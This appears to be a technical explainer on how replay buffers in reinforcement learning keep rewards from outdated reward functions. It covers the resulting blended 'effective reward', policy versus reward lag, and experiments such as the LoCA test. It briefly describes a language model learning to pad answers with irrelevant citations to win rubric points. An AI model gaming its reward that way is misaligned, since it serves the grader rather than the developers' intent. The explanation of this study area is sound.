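# Experience Replay and Stale Rollouts When the Reward Changes

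## How does stored experience come to carry an outdated reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that rates the result. A game-playing agent receives points, while a language model that answers a mathematics question might receive 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The agent picks its actions using a rule called the policy, which is now almost always a neural network. Training adjusts that network so that actions with good results become more probable. A language model is itself a policy, since it takes a prompt and the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one).

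A rollout is one recorded run of a policy, such as a full game or a complete response to a prompt. Many systems keep old rollouts in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Each stored rollout includes the reward it earned at the time. If the developers later change the reward function, the stored rewards stay the same, and training on them continues to push the policy toward whatever the old reward function favoured.

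Training aims at the return: the sum of all rewards from now on, with each later reward multiplied by one more factor of γ, a discount slightly below 1. Nobody knows the return while the game is still running, so many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict it. In Q-learning, one of the older methods, the critic Q(s, a) predicts the return from taking action a in state s. Each update moves that prediction toward the target

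$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′.

An on-policy algorithm learns from rollouts of the current policy and then throws them away, a practice that *Buffer Matters* (2026), a paper on language-model reasoning, calls "use-once-and-discard". An off-policy algorithm can also learn from data produced by other policies, including earlier versions of its own. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the best next action, regardless of which one the agent took. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that off-policy data are not guaranteed to be harmless with neural networks.

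### What one record holds

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the idea of replay to Lin's *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992). Lin defined an experience as a state, the action the agent took there, the state that followed, and the reward. The overview adds a flag for the end of an episode. A household robot might store "in the hallway, went left, arrived in the kitchen, reward 1".

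That 1 is stored as a plain number, and it doesn't change unless someone writes code to recompute it. When the Q-learning target above is computed from this record, the value of the next state comes from the current critic, but r is still the reward from when the record was collected.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the conversation so far, and the action is the response. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, built a replay buffer for such models. Each record holds a rollout, its reward, the training step at which they collected it, and the probabilities the policy assigned to its tokens when generating them. The documentation of rLLM, a software library for this kind of training, shows a similar record, with the prompt tokens, the response tokens, a log probability for each response token,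 and the reward as a single decimal number. No field identifies the grader (the reward model, judge or checking program that assigned the score) or its version, though a team could add that to the free-form metadata field.

An old score can also affect other parts of the record. The rLLM structure has room for an advantage. In group-based methods such as GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, the advantage is a response's score minus the mean score of all responses to the same prompt, including that one, often divided by the group's standard deviation. One variant of Ma and colleagues' method samples records with larger absolute rewards more often for training, with a discount for age. It fixes the reward part of this priority at collection, so after a revision, an outdated score would affect both what the model learns from a record and how often it trains on that record.

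### Why anyone keeps old experience

*Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1991) tested replay as one of three ways to speed up slow learning algorithms. Lin's longer 1992 paper argues that a learner that uses each experience only once wastes rare experiences and harmful ones, such as those in which the agent is damaged. Damage was common in the tests because the agent had to find food while avoiding obstacles and moving enemies. Replay also speeds up credit assignment. When a reward arrives only at the end of a long chain of actions, a single pass through the chain assigns little credit to the early actions, so repeated passes help, especially in reverse order.

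Lin wrote that experience replay requires the laws governing the agent's environment not to change, or at least not rapidly, because otherwise past experiences "may become irrelevant or even harmful". In Lin's setup, the environment supplied the reward, so a new reward rule would count as a change in those laws.

Lin also found that replaying actions from old policies hurt learning when the current policy would hardly ever choose them, so the algorithm skipped any record whose action had fallen below a threshold probability. One of the two learners did best with a threshold of about 0.2. The other, a Q-learner, did about equally well at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and badly with no threshold. Because the filter depends only on the action's probability, the algorithm still replays records with old rewards if their actions remain probable.

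Ma and colleagues credit the 2015 paper on DQN, the deep Q-network, with making replay popular. DQN learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. The first paper on it, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), describes a memory of the last N records from which the algorithm draws uniformly at random. This is a FIFO buffer, so when it is full, each new record replaces the oldest. Replay lets the algorithm reuse data, and the random draws break up the correlation between consecutive frames, which look much alike. It also makes learning more stable. In on-policy learning, the current parameters determine the next batch of data, and this feedback loop can cause oscillations, which training on the output of many past policies damps. An Atari game awards the same points for the same event throughout training, so the reward in a DQN record stays current even though the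 policy that produced it may be outdated.

Reusing experience is attractive again with language models because rollouts take so long to produce. Ma and colleagues describe a search agent that trains on 128 prompts at a time, with 8 rollouts per prompt and up to 5 searches per rollout. Each batch can require over 5,000 retrieval calls, and producing rollouts can take more than 70% of the training time. An on-policy algorithm uses each batch for only one update. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, keep individual rollouts for reuse but delete any that exceed a set age in training steps, on the grounds that language-model policies drift quickly. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes a more cautious design, in which the buffer keeps only prompts of medium difficulty and the current policy writes new responses to them each time. These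 responses are scored afresh, so no old rewards are reused.

### How a reward changes during training

A reward version is one fixed state of the reward function or grader, in force until somebody or something revises it. In some systems revision is part of the method. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had no reward function to start from. They showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and trained a network, the reward model, to predict which clip a person would prefer:

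$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}},$$

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of predicted reward over each clip. The policy trained on those predictions while new human comparisons kept arriving and the reward model kept refitting. Every refit produces a new reward version. Two versions can even agree on every comparison and still give different numbers, because adding the same constant to every reward cancels out of the formula when the clips are equally long. Christiano and colleagues normalised the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread, partly because the comparisons leave their position open.

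A reward can also change without anyone modifying it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a later method for learning from human preferences, first lets the agent explore without human feedback and rewards it for novelty. The bonus for a state is the logarithm of its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states already in the buffer. If that distance is 4 early on, the bonus is about 1.39. As the agent visits more of the neighbourhood, the distance might fall to 1.5, which lowers the bonus for the same state to about 0.41. In the published pseudocode, the agent computes the bonus when it reaches the state and stores it, so the early record stays at 1.39 until something overwrites it.

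A stored reward can also become outdated when someone corrects the grader. In much language-model training, the grader is a program that checks an answer and returns 0 or 1. *Buffer Matters* describes it as deterministic, but that guarantees the same score for the same response only while the program is unchanged. Suppose a checker rejects "0.5" because the answer key reads "1/2", and a developer fixes the bug. Every stored response that ended in "0.5" keeps its 0, so training on it still discourages a correct answer.

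Rubrics, the written criteria that a judge model applies to responses, change instead because the developers decide they want something else. For example, a rubric might give a point for citing sources, and the policy might learn to pad its answers with irrelevant citations. If the developers then reword the item so that a citation has to support the claim next to it, the padded responses already in the buffer still have the point they got under the old wording.

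Changing the task altogether is the extreme case. In *Same State, Different Task*, Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) use a small world of four rooms in which the goal moves to another room between tasks. They point out that a shared replay buffer will then hold the same state and action with different rewards. A critic that receives only the state and the action cannot tell these records apart.

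### Policy lag and reward lag

A stored rollout can be out of date in two ways, and writers often call data "stale" without saying which they mean. Policy lag is the number of policy updates between the version that produced the rollout and the version now training on it. Reward lag is the number of reward revisions between the version that scored the rollout and the current one.

Two records with similar policy lags can have different reward lags. Suppose a run revises its reward after every 250 policy updates and is now at update 900. A record from update 760 has a policy lag of 140 and a reward lag of 0. A record from update 740 has a policy lag of 160 and a reward lag of 1, because it predates the revision at update 750. The age limit of Yoo and colleagues and the age discount of Ma and colleagues both count training steps, so either rule would treat these two records almost alike.

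| | Current score | Old score |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresh policy** | An on-policy run that grades each response and trains on it at once | A response from the latest model, graded minutes before a developer repaired the checker |
| **Old policy** | A DQN buffer on Atari, where the scoring rule never changes | A buffer of rollouts that an earlier reward model scored and nobody has rescored |

The case in the top right cell can occur in the setup of Christiano and colleagues, where the policy and the reward model train asynchronously. The reward model can be refit after it has scored a rollout but before the policy has learned from that rollout. Language-model pipelines that generate and train in parallel leave a similar gap.

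### What the importance ratio corrects

The standard correction for policy lag is the importance ratio, which is the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. Suppose the old policy chose action A 80% of the time and action B 20%, while the current policy chooses A 40% of the time and B 60%. The ratio is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for A and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for B.

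Ten records from the old policy will typically contain eight A's and two B's. Suppose the old reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The plain average of the stored rewards is then 0.8, which is the old policy's average reward. Weighting each reward by its ratio gives (8 × 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 3 × 0)/10 = 0.4, which is the average the current policy would get under the old reward.

If the developers then reverse the reward, so that A scores 0 and B scores 1, the current policy's true average reward becomes 0.6. The weighted average of the stored scores is still 0.4, because the ratio doesn't include the reward. Only rescoring the ten records corrects the estimate, to (8 × 0.5 × 0 + 2 × 3 × 1)/10 = 0.6. Similarly, a ratio of 1 on every record, as in a fresh rollout, wouldn't show that the scores are current.

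Even where the correction applies, it makes the estimate less precise. Ma and colleagues measure this loss by the effective sample size, the number of fresh records that would give an equally good estimate. It equals n/(1 + Var ρ), where n is the number of old records and Var ρ is the variance of the ratio under the old policy. In the example the variance is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 3² − 1 = 1, so ten old records give as good an estimate as five new ones. Ma and colleagues show that the effective sample size falls at least exponentially as the two policies diverge, as measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of difference, so they argue for discounting records by age.

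### Why the first preference learners avoided replay

Christiano and colleagues (2017) wrote that their learned reward might be non-stationary, so they preferred algorithms robust to such changes. This led them to policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's action probabilities directly. They used A2C for the Atari games and TRPO for simulated robots, both of which are on-policy. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues write that Christiano's team chose on-policy methods because these cope better with a reward that changes as it learns from people. *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference learning (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), repeats this explanation, but it shares three authors with *PEBBLE* and so adds little independent support.

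An algorithm that discards each rollout after one update keeps no old scores, so its scores can be out of date only by the few reward revisions that might occur between scoring and training. Its networks, however, are still affected by their training on earlier rewards. Christiano and colleagues had to adjust TRPO's entropy bonus, a term that keeps the policy trying varied actions, because TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy and may explore too little when the reward is changing.

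Lee and colleagues objected that on-policy learning needs a great deal of experience and, in their view, also makes poor use of human feedback. An off-policy learner would use both more efficiently, but they warned that its training can become unstable when the replay buffer still contains rewards assigned by earlier reward models. They kept the buffer and rescored all of it each time the reward model changed.

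## What does a learner optimise when its data mix several reward versions?

A buffer that isn't rescored can hold different rewards for the same state and action, but a critic makes only one prediction for each state and action. Most critics learn by minimising squared error, which pulls that prediction toward the average. When old and new rewards differ, the learner trains on a blend, in proportions that depend on how many records of each the buffer holds for that state and action.

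### The effective reward

The simplest case is a table with a separate entry for every pair of state and action. Suppose the buffer contains n records for state s and action a, with stored rewards r₁ to rₙ, and a single entry x has to predict them all. The squared error is Σ(x − rᵢ)². Its slope, 2Σ(x − rᵢ), is zero only when x is the mean of the stored rewards. Grouping the records by the version that scored them gives

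$$\bar r(s,a) = \sum_k w_k(s,a)\, r_k(s,a),$$

where r_k(s, a) is the reward that version k assigns (or its average, if the grader is noisy) and w_k(s, a) is the share of the records at that state and action that version k scored. This average is the effective reward. If seven of ten records carry a 4 and the other three carry a 1, the effective reward is 3.1, which no version ever assigned.

The closest published form of this formula comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assigns a reward of zero to every record that lacks one. It defines the effective reward at a state and action as the average of the true rewards and the added zeros, weighted by their counts. Outdated scores enter the average in the same way as those zeros.

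Q-learning doesn't predict the reward separately, but the reward enters its target as a plain sum, so the same averaging applies. Once the values stop changing, each one equals the mean of its targets:

$$Q(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a'} Q(s'_i,a'),$$

where s′ᵢ is the next state in record i. The optimal values of a decision problem satisfy this same equation if the problem's reward is r̄ and its chances of reaching each next state match the frequencies in the buffer. Q-learning on a fixed buffer therefore solves that problem, as if r̄ had been the reward all along.

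*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) proves a version of this result for a single reward function. It shows that Q-learning on a fixed batch converges to the optimal values of a decision problem built from the batch's own transition counts. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) defines a similar problem in which both the rewards and the transitions are estimated from the data. The idea extends easily to several reward versions, because an algorithm that samples at random from a frozen buffer can't distinguish an outdated reward from an unlucky one. If the buffer records a reward of 4 for reaching a goal seven times and a reward of 1 three times, the algorithm learns as if the goal gave a reward of 4 with a probability of 70% and 1 otherwise.

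The result assumes that each state-action pair has its own table entry, that the buffer's contents stay fixed, and that every record keeps some chance of being selected. The step sizes must also shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. With a constant step size, the values keep fluctuating around the solution. A pair that never appears in the buffer keeps its initial value.

Policy lag alone doesn't bias r̄ under these assumptions because, for a given state and action, the reward and next state don't depend on which policy chose the action. An old policy does affect the weights, though, because it determines how its records are distributed across states and actions.

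The weights are simple counts only if every record is equally likely to be drawn. Otherwise, w_k is the share of draws at that state and action that return a score from version k. Szlak and Shamir (2021) deliberately used this dependence on sampling in *Replay For Safety*. Each update in their algorithm uses either a fresh experience or a replayed one. They proved that if the replay probabilities converge, table-based Q-learning converges to the solution of a problem with altered rewards and transitions. They assumed that the environment's reward rule stays fixed, but the altered reward in their setup also depends on how often each stored reward is drawn.

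Szlak and Shamir tested the idea in a small grid where some moves gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, an average of 20. Ordinary Q-learning took the shortest path through these moves. When they replayed the worst outcomes of the most variable moves far more often than the others, the agent learned a longer path that avoided those moves. If half of the updates for such a move used new experience and the other half replayed a −100, its effective reward would be 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−100) = −40, even though no stored reward had changed. By the same logic, a sampling rule that reserves a fixed share of draws for old records keeps a fixed share of the old reward in r̄, however long training continues.

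### When does the learner switch goals?

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, used a test with two goals, each of which ends the episode. Reaching goal T1 pays 4 at first and 1 after the reward changes. Reaching goal T2 pays 2 throughout, and nothing else pays anything. If w is the share of old records among those at T1, the effective reward there is

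$$4w + 1(1-w) = 1 + 3w.$$

Ignoring discounting, the learner prefers T1 as long as 1 + 3w is greater than 2, or when old records make up more than a third of those at T1. With 300 old records there, it needs more than 600 new ones before it switches to T2, even though T2 was the better choice as soon as the reward changed.

Discounting moves this threshold, because a nearer reward loses less of its value. If T1 is d steps nearer than T2, the learner prefers T1 while 1 + 3w is greater than 2γᵈ. With γ = 0.95, the threshold for w is about 0.18 from a starting point where T1 is five steps nearer, and about 0.53 from one where it is five steps farther away. At w = 0.3, the agent still heads for T1 from the first starting point but heads for T2 from the second. The old reward favours T1 from both points and the new one favours T2, so for a while the policy follows the old version in one part of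 the map and the new version in another.

With only two versions, the error in the effective reward is

$$\bar r - r_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\,(r_{\text{old}} - r_{\text{new}}).$$

The error is the share of old records multiplied by the size of the reward change. Old records cause no error where the revision left the reward unchanged, so a buffer that is 95% old might contain no wrong rewards. But a single wrong reward can have wide effects. In the test by Wan and colleagues, the two reward versions differ only at T1, yet the best policy changes in almost every state because nearly every route leads to one goal or the other.

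The formula also bounds the loss in return. If the error is at most ε everywhere, replacing the new reward with r̄ changes any policy's return by at most ε/(1 − γ). The best policy for r̄ therefore falls short of the best policy for the new reward by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100, and an error of 0.05 per step could reduce the return by up to 10. The loss is this large only if all the errors favour the wrong policy.

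### Why the result is not one uniform average

When half of a learner's buffer is old, the old share still varies across states and actions because the agent visits some more often than others. The learner would optimise half of the old reward function plus half of the new one if the old share were one half at every state and action.

If a buffer holds a million records, and the only 100 that predate the change are also the only records at T1, then old records make up 0.01% of the buffer but 100% of the data at T1, where the effective reward is still 4. A state that the agent hasn't revisited since the change keeps its old reward in full, however much new data has arrived from other states. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes a similar imbalance in a grid version of the two-goal test. At one stage, new rewards greatly outnumber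 old ones around T1, while the buffer still has records from before the change for the rest of the grid.

The difference can also produce behaviour that no uniform average of the old and new rewards would explain. Suppose T1 has a north door and a south door, and a table stores entering by each door as a separate state-action pair. The agent has used the north door often since the change, so nine in ten of its records are new and the effective reward there is 1.3. It hasn't used the south door since the change, so the reward there still appears to be 4. The agent will walk around the building to the south door. Under the old reward, the new reward or any uniform average of them, both doors would give the same reward, and the agent would have no reason to pass the nearer one.

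*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* studies what happens when unlabelled records are given a reward of zero. If the share of correctly labelled records is the same everywhere, the added zeros multiply every reward by the same constant, so the best policy doesn't change. The paper's analysis finds no additional loss from the wrong rewards in this case. But suppose action A has a true reward of 0.8 and action B has 0.5, and half of A's records have their true reward, compared with 90% of B's. The effective rewards are then 0.40 and 0.45, so the learner picks the worse action. In the paper's bound, the loss from wrong rewards grows when the learned policy avoids actions that are common in the data and have high true rewards, but are mostly mislabelled as zero.

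The same analysis gives a reason to keep records with wrong rewards. They still correctly record which states follow which actions, and more data make the estimates of those transitions more accurate. In the bound, the error from limited data grows with the square of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), while the error from wrong rewards grows only linearly. With a long horizon and few correctly labelled records, the extra data can reduce error more than the wrong rewards increase it. The analysis covers fixed datasets with rewards wrongly set to zero, not a revised grader, but the same trade-off applies when old scores are wrong and old transitions are right.

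### Compromises that neither version favours

An option can score highest under a blend of rewards without scoring highest under any one of them. Suppose an agent chooses among three options, and two reward versions score them as follows.

| Option | Version 1 | Version 2 | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 6 |

When the two versions have equal shares of the data at every option, the learner selects Z, although X has the highest reward under version 1 and Y has the highest under version 2. If version 2 is current, the agent gets a reward of 6 instead of the 10 it would get from Y. The learner selects Z as long as version 1's share is between 40% and 60%. Outside that range, it selects the option with the highest reward under whichever version has the larger share.

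An option can be best under the mix but under neither version only if there are at least three options. With only two, and the same weights for both, the difference in value between them under the mix is a weighted average of their differences under the two versions, which can't be positive if neither difference is. The example also shows that the learner doesn't average the best values of the two versions. The best value is 10 under each version but only 6 under the mix, because no single option earns 10 under both.

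Kessler and colleagues trained an agent on two simulated pendulum tasks, one rewarding it for holding the pendulum at +90° and the other at −90°. They trained on each task three times, switching every 20,000 steps, and kept the data from both in one buffer. The agent learned to hold the pendulum at 0°, which is poor for both tasks. Averaging the two rewards into r̄ could explain this if the penalty grows with the square of the angle from the target. At +90° the average penalty is (0² + 180²)/2 = 16,200, while at 0° it is (90² + 90²)/2 = 8,100. If the penalty grew in proportion to the angle, every position between the two targets would have the same average, so the angle that maximises r̄ depends on the shape of the reward as well as on the mix of data.

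Kessler and colleagues write that an agent with such a buffer "will not converge". If they mean that it never learns to solve either task, their claim is consistent with the table-based result. If they mean that it never settles, their claim conflicts with that result for a frozen buffer, and with the behaviour of their own agent, which did settle on a position.

When the weights are the same for every option, the learner never picks an option that is worse than some other option under every version, but with unequal weights it can. Suppose a reward model is refit and the new version gives every response 6 points less. Option V falls from 10 to 4 and option U from 9 to 3, so V is better by one point under both versions. The agent uses V all the time, and nine in ten of V's records are new, so V's effective reward is 4.6. The agent hasn't tried U since the refit, so U's effective reward is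 still 9, and the learner switches to U. Both versions rank the responses in the same order, so the mistake comes entirely from mixing their scales. Normalising the rewards of every version to a common mean, as Christiano and colleagues did, guards against such a shift.

### What a neural network changes

A network uses the same parameters to make predictions for every state and action, so training on one record also changes its predictions for others. If it can't distinguish two states, it predicts a single average across both. For example, if one state has 90 new records with a reward of 1 and the other has 10 old records with a reward of 4, the network predicts 1.3 for both. This is a useful correction if the second state's reward has also fallen to 1, because the network learns about the change without revisiting that state, but it introduces an error if the reward there is still 4.

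Sharing parameters also creates a problem that a table doesn't have. A network that learns from a large buffer keeps fitting the old task's rewards, which Wan and colleagues call interference. A small buffer instead causes catastrophic forgetting, where the network loses correct predictions for places the agent hasn't visited recently. Removing old records would bring r̄ up to date in a table and leave every other entry unchanged, but in a network it also removes the examples that keep its other predictions accurate.

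The network has no data for some of the values it predicts. *MAD-TD* (2024) points out that the learning target uses the value of the current policy's next action, which might never appear in the buffer, even if the buffer covers both the old and new policies well. A table would keep its initial value for that action, but a network guesses from similar inputs, and the learner then passes that guess back to earlier states.

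*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* measured how much a mismatch between policies can harm learning even when the reward never changes. Two agents learned to control a simulated hopping robot from an identical stream of a million records, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other agent performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable. A deep learner might therefore do badly on old data because a different policy collected it, whether or not the rewards are outdated. An experiment has to hold the age of that policy constant to separate the effect of outdated rewards from the effect of policy mismatch.

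The averaging also depends on squared error. A predictor that minimises absolute error learns the median of the stored rewards, so at T1 it would predict 4 while old records were the majority and 1 once they were the minority. If we ignore discounting, the learner would switch to T2 when the old share fell below a half instead of a third.

The table describes a language model even more loosely. Two long responses to the same prompt are almost never identical, so nearly every record is the only one of its kind, and its weight on the old version is either 0 or 1. The network then averages the versions only by generalising across responses. If the old version rewards padded answers and the new one penalises them, the same parameters have to fit conflicting rewards for different responses that share this feature. Methods that compare responses to the same prompt have a further problem when the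 scores within one group come from different versions.

### Lowered rewards and raised rewards

The formula suggests that when an agent collects its own data, r̄ responds differently to a falling reward than to a rising one, but this is not an experimental result.

In the two-goal example, the reward at T1 falls from 4 to 1. The learner still prefers T1, so it keeps going there, and each visit adds a correct record. If the buffer holds 300 old records and discards nothing, the effective reward falls to 2 after about 600 more visits, which takes about 600 episodes if the agent reaches T1 in every episode.

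In the reverse case, T1 gave a reward of 1 in the past and gives 4 now. The learner prefers T2, so it does not choose T1. Raising T1's effective reward from 1 to 2 would take only 150 new records there, a quarter as many as in the first case. But if the agent reaches T1 only by random exploration, say once in every 100 episodes, collecting those records takes 15,000 episodes. With no exploration, the agent collects no new records at T1, and T1's effective reward stays at 1.

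*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* supports the first half of this argument. It notes that an agent that overestimates an unfamiliar action and is free to act will try it, collect data and correct the estimate. An agent confined to a fixed dataset can't do this. The paper discusses errors of generalisation, but an outdated high reward leads to the same sequence.

Even the correction of a lowered reward tends to stop early. Once the effective reward at T1 drops just below 2, the agent switches to T2 and stops collecting records at T1. Its estimate for T1 then stays near 2, although the true reward is 1. This error does no harm while the reward at T2 is 2. But if a later revision cuts the reward at T2 to 1.5, the agent will eventually return to T1, where it gets only 1.

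Fixing the checker that wrongly rejected "0.5" raises the reward for such answers. After training against the faulty checker, the policy seldom writes them, so few new records show the higher reward. Replacing the old citation rubric lowers the reward for padded answers, and a policy that still produces them will soon receive the lower score. A developer can therefore expect fresh data to help more after making a grader stricter than after making it more lenient.

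There are exceptions. A network may generalise from responses that the policy does produce, and deliberate exploration can reach avoided actions sooner. Rescoring doesn't depend on new visits, provided the buffer still contains a record of the avoided action.

### Which reward is the run optimising?

The learner can be said to optimise the latest reward version, the version in force when each record was scored, or the mixture of versions, and each answer is correct about something different.

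The developers intend the run to optimise the latest reward version. That version accurately describes the actual training signal only if no old scores remain or the revision didn't affect them. Calling it the run's objective would hide every error in the examples above.

Each record can be correctly labelled with the reward version in force when it was scored, but these labels don't give the learner an objective, because records of the same state and action may have different rewards. If the critic received the version as an extra input, it could learn a separate value for each version, and someone would then have to decide which version's value the agent should act on.

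*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines that decision for people whose preferences change, perhaps because an AI system has influenced them. It calls a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function that could come into force. Choosing among X, Y and Z is such a problem, because X is best under one version and Y under the other. The paper compares eight objectives. One judges each moment by the preferences held at that moment, another judges everything by the final preferences, and a third judges everything by the initial ones. The paper finds flaws in all eight and suggests there may be no definitive notion of the best policy when preferences change.

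A developer who repairs a broken checker has an easier decision, because the new version is meant to replace the old one. But the mixture is still an odd objective. The closest of the eight objectives averages the reward functions by how likely each would be at a given time if the AI system did nothing, and those weights are the same for every state and action at that time. The weights in r̄ depend on where the agent happened to go and which records the buffer kept, and nobody would choose them to define what the agent should do.

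The mixture r̄ still describes the reward that the updates push toward. This is exact for a tabular learner with a fixed buffer. In a live run, every new record changes the mixture's weights, so r̄ is only the current objective, and the policy may never catch up with it. How much weight the old rewards keep depends on how quickly the buffer replaces its records for the state-action pairs that matter.

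None of this shows what the trained policy wants, or whether it wants anything. An agent that learned to choose Z from an equal mix behaves just like one trained on a single reward of 5, 5 and 6, or of 1, 2 and 3, because a single choice depends only on which option ranks highest. Its behaviour therefore can't show that its data mixed two reward versions. The formula also doesn't determine how the policy will act in situations that no record covers, because that depends on how the network generalises.

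## What happens in experiments when the reward changes but the buffer does not?

The averaging result is exact only for a table and a fixed buffer, so experiments are needed to show whether neural-network agents behave the same way. The experiments described here date from 2020 to 2023 and use small tasks: grids, a toy car, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm. The newest agent tested, DreamerV2, already had a successor in 2023. Because the tasks are small, the experimenters know the correct reward everywhere and can see exactly which of an agent's predictions are out of date.

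### The Local Change Adaptation test

The two-goal example in the previous section comes from the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, which van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The LoCA Regret*. They designed it to identify model-based agents, not to study old rewards. Model-based agents learn to predict the next state and reward after each action, then plan with those predictions. If such an agent finds that one goal has lost its value, it should change its route from every starting point, including those it hasn't visited since. Neuroscientists use similar tests to distinguish planning from habit in people and rodents.

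The test has three phases. In Phase 1, the agent trains with a reward of 4 at T1, starting from points all over the map. In Phase 2, the reward at T1 drops to 1, and every training episode starts in a small zone around T1. The zone has a one-way boundary, so the agent can't leave and sees only this part of the map. In Phase 3, the rewards stay the same, but the agent can again start anywhere. Nobody tells the agent that the reward has changed.

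The one-way zone makes the test strict because it stops the agent from roaming freely after the change. With free movement, most algorithms could eventually relearn the task by trial and error. In Phase 2 the agent never sees T2, so it can do well from the rest of the map only by combining what it has just learned about T1 with what it remembers about everywhere else.

In the original version, scoring began in Phase 3. The experimenters paused training at intervals and measured the fraction f of test episodes, starting midway between the goals, in which the agent reached T2 in time. The score is the regret,

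$$\text{regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta,$$

where Δ is the number of training steps between two measurements. An agent that heads for T2 from the beginning of Phase 3 has a regret of zero.

On a 25-by-4 grid, Q-learning had a regret of about 39,500 steps. An agent that learned a table of transitions and rewards, and recomputed all its values at every step, had zero regret, even when van Seijen and colleagues made its model learn ten times more slowly. A third agent learned the same kind of model but updated only the value of its current state, and its regret was about 1,700 steps. An accurate model is therefore not enough if the agent doesn't use it to update the values of other states.

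Wan and colleagues used a simpler score, the average return from starting points across the map, measured in every phase. They called an agent adaptive if it came close to the best possible return in both Phase 1 and Phase 2. They stopped using the regret to grade adaptivity because the agent sees the whole map again in Phase 3, so better exploration or better features can shorten its recovery as much as planning can.

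### Failures without old rewards in the data

An agent can fail in Phase 2 even if all its rewards are current. Wan and colleagues showed this with table-based agents that had no replay buffer. Each agent kept a running estimate of the reward for every state and action, and each visit moved that estimate a fifth of the way toward the reward just received. Once the reward at T1 is 1, an estimate of 4 falls below 2 after five visits, since 1 + 3 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 1.98. Old rewards therefore can't explain a failure that lasts for the 50,000 steps of Phase 2.

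Three model-based agents learned about equally fast in Phase 1, but only one adapted in Phase 2. The agent that adapted recomputed the value of a randomly chosen state at every step, so the new value of T1 gradually spread through the whole grid. Another agent recomputed only the value of its current state. It never left the zone around T1 in Phase 2, so every state outside the zone kept its value from Phase 1.

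The remaining agent also updated states at random, but its model predicted two steps ahead instead of one. The state after two steps depends on the agent's second action, and the model was trained on data from a policy that headed for T1. For states outside the zone, its predictions were still based on the second action the old policy would have taken. This is a form of policy lag inside the model, and it would remain even if every stored reward were correct.

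Returns in Phase 2 can also be misleading. Sarsa(λ), a simple model-free agent, scored higher than both planners that failed because it still walked to T1 and collected the reduced reward of 1, while the planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

MuZero, a planning algorithm for board games and Atari, also failed to adapt when van Seijen and colleagues tested it on a task with a car on a hill. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the estimate of the state's value that MuZero stores in each record. MuZero calculates this estimate by searching ahead when it collects the record, and later uses it in training targets. For a record from outside the zone, the stored reward of 0 is still correct after the change, but the stored value is based on T1's old reward of 4. Correcting every stored reward would not change these values. Wan and colleagues based this explanation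 on an analysis of the algorithm and didn't test it by changing what MuZero stores.

One agent, a modified version of an older algorithm called linear Dyna, did adapt on the car task. It learned its reward model from each new step as it happened, without replay. Its buffer stored only states, without old rewards, so the agent could plan from old states using the rewards that its current model predicted. It came close to the best possible return in Phase 2, but it needed a large buffer, because states from the zone quickly pushed everything else out of a small one.

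### PlaNet and DreamerV2 with the buffer kept or cleared

PlaNet and DreamerV2 each use sequences from a replay buffer to train a world model, a neural network that predicts the agent's observations and rewards. PlaNet uses the world model to search for a good series of actions at every step. DreamerV2 uses it to generate imaginary rollouts and trains a policy and a critic on them.

Wan and colleagues tested both agents on a simulated arm made of two connected bars, which the agents saw only as 64-by-64-pixel images. The goals were two circular targets in opposite corners. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the arm earned a target's reward for every step its tip spent inside it. One variant of each agent kept every record in its buffer. The other cleared its buffer at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions.

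Neither agent adapted in Phase 2, whether the buffer was kept or cleared, but DreamerV2's reward predictions show that the reasons differed. With the buffer kept, the world model overestimated the reward at T1. With the buffer cleared, it correctly predicted 1 at T1, but its predictions for the rest of the map were completely wrong because it no longer had any data from there. PlaNet's predictions were similar.

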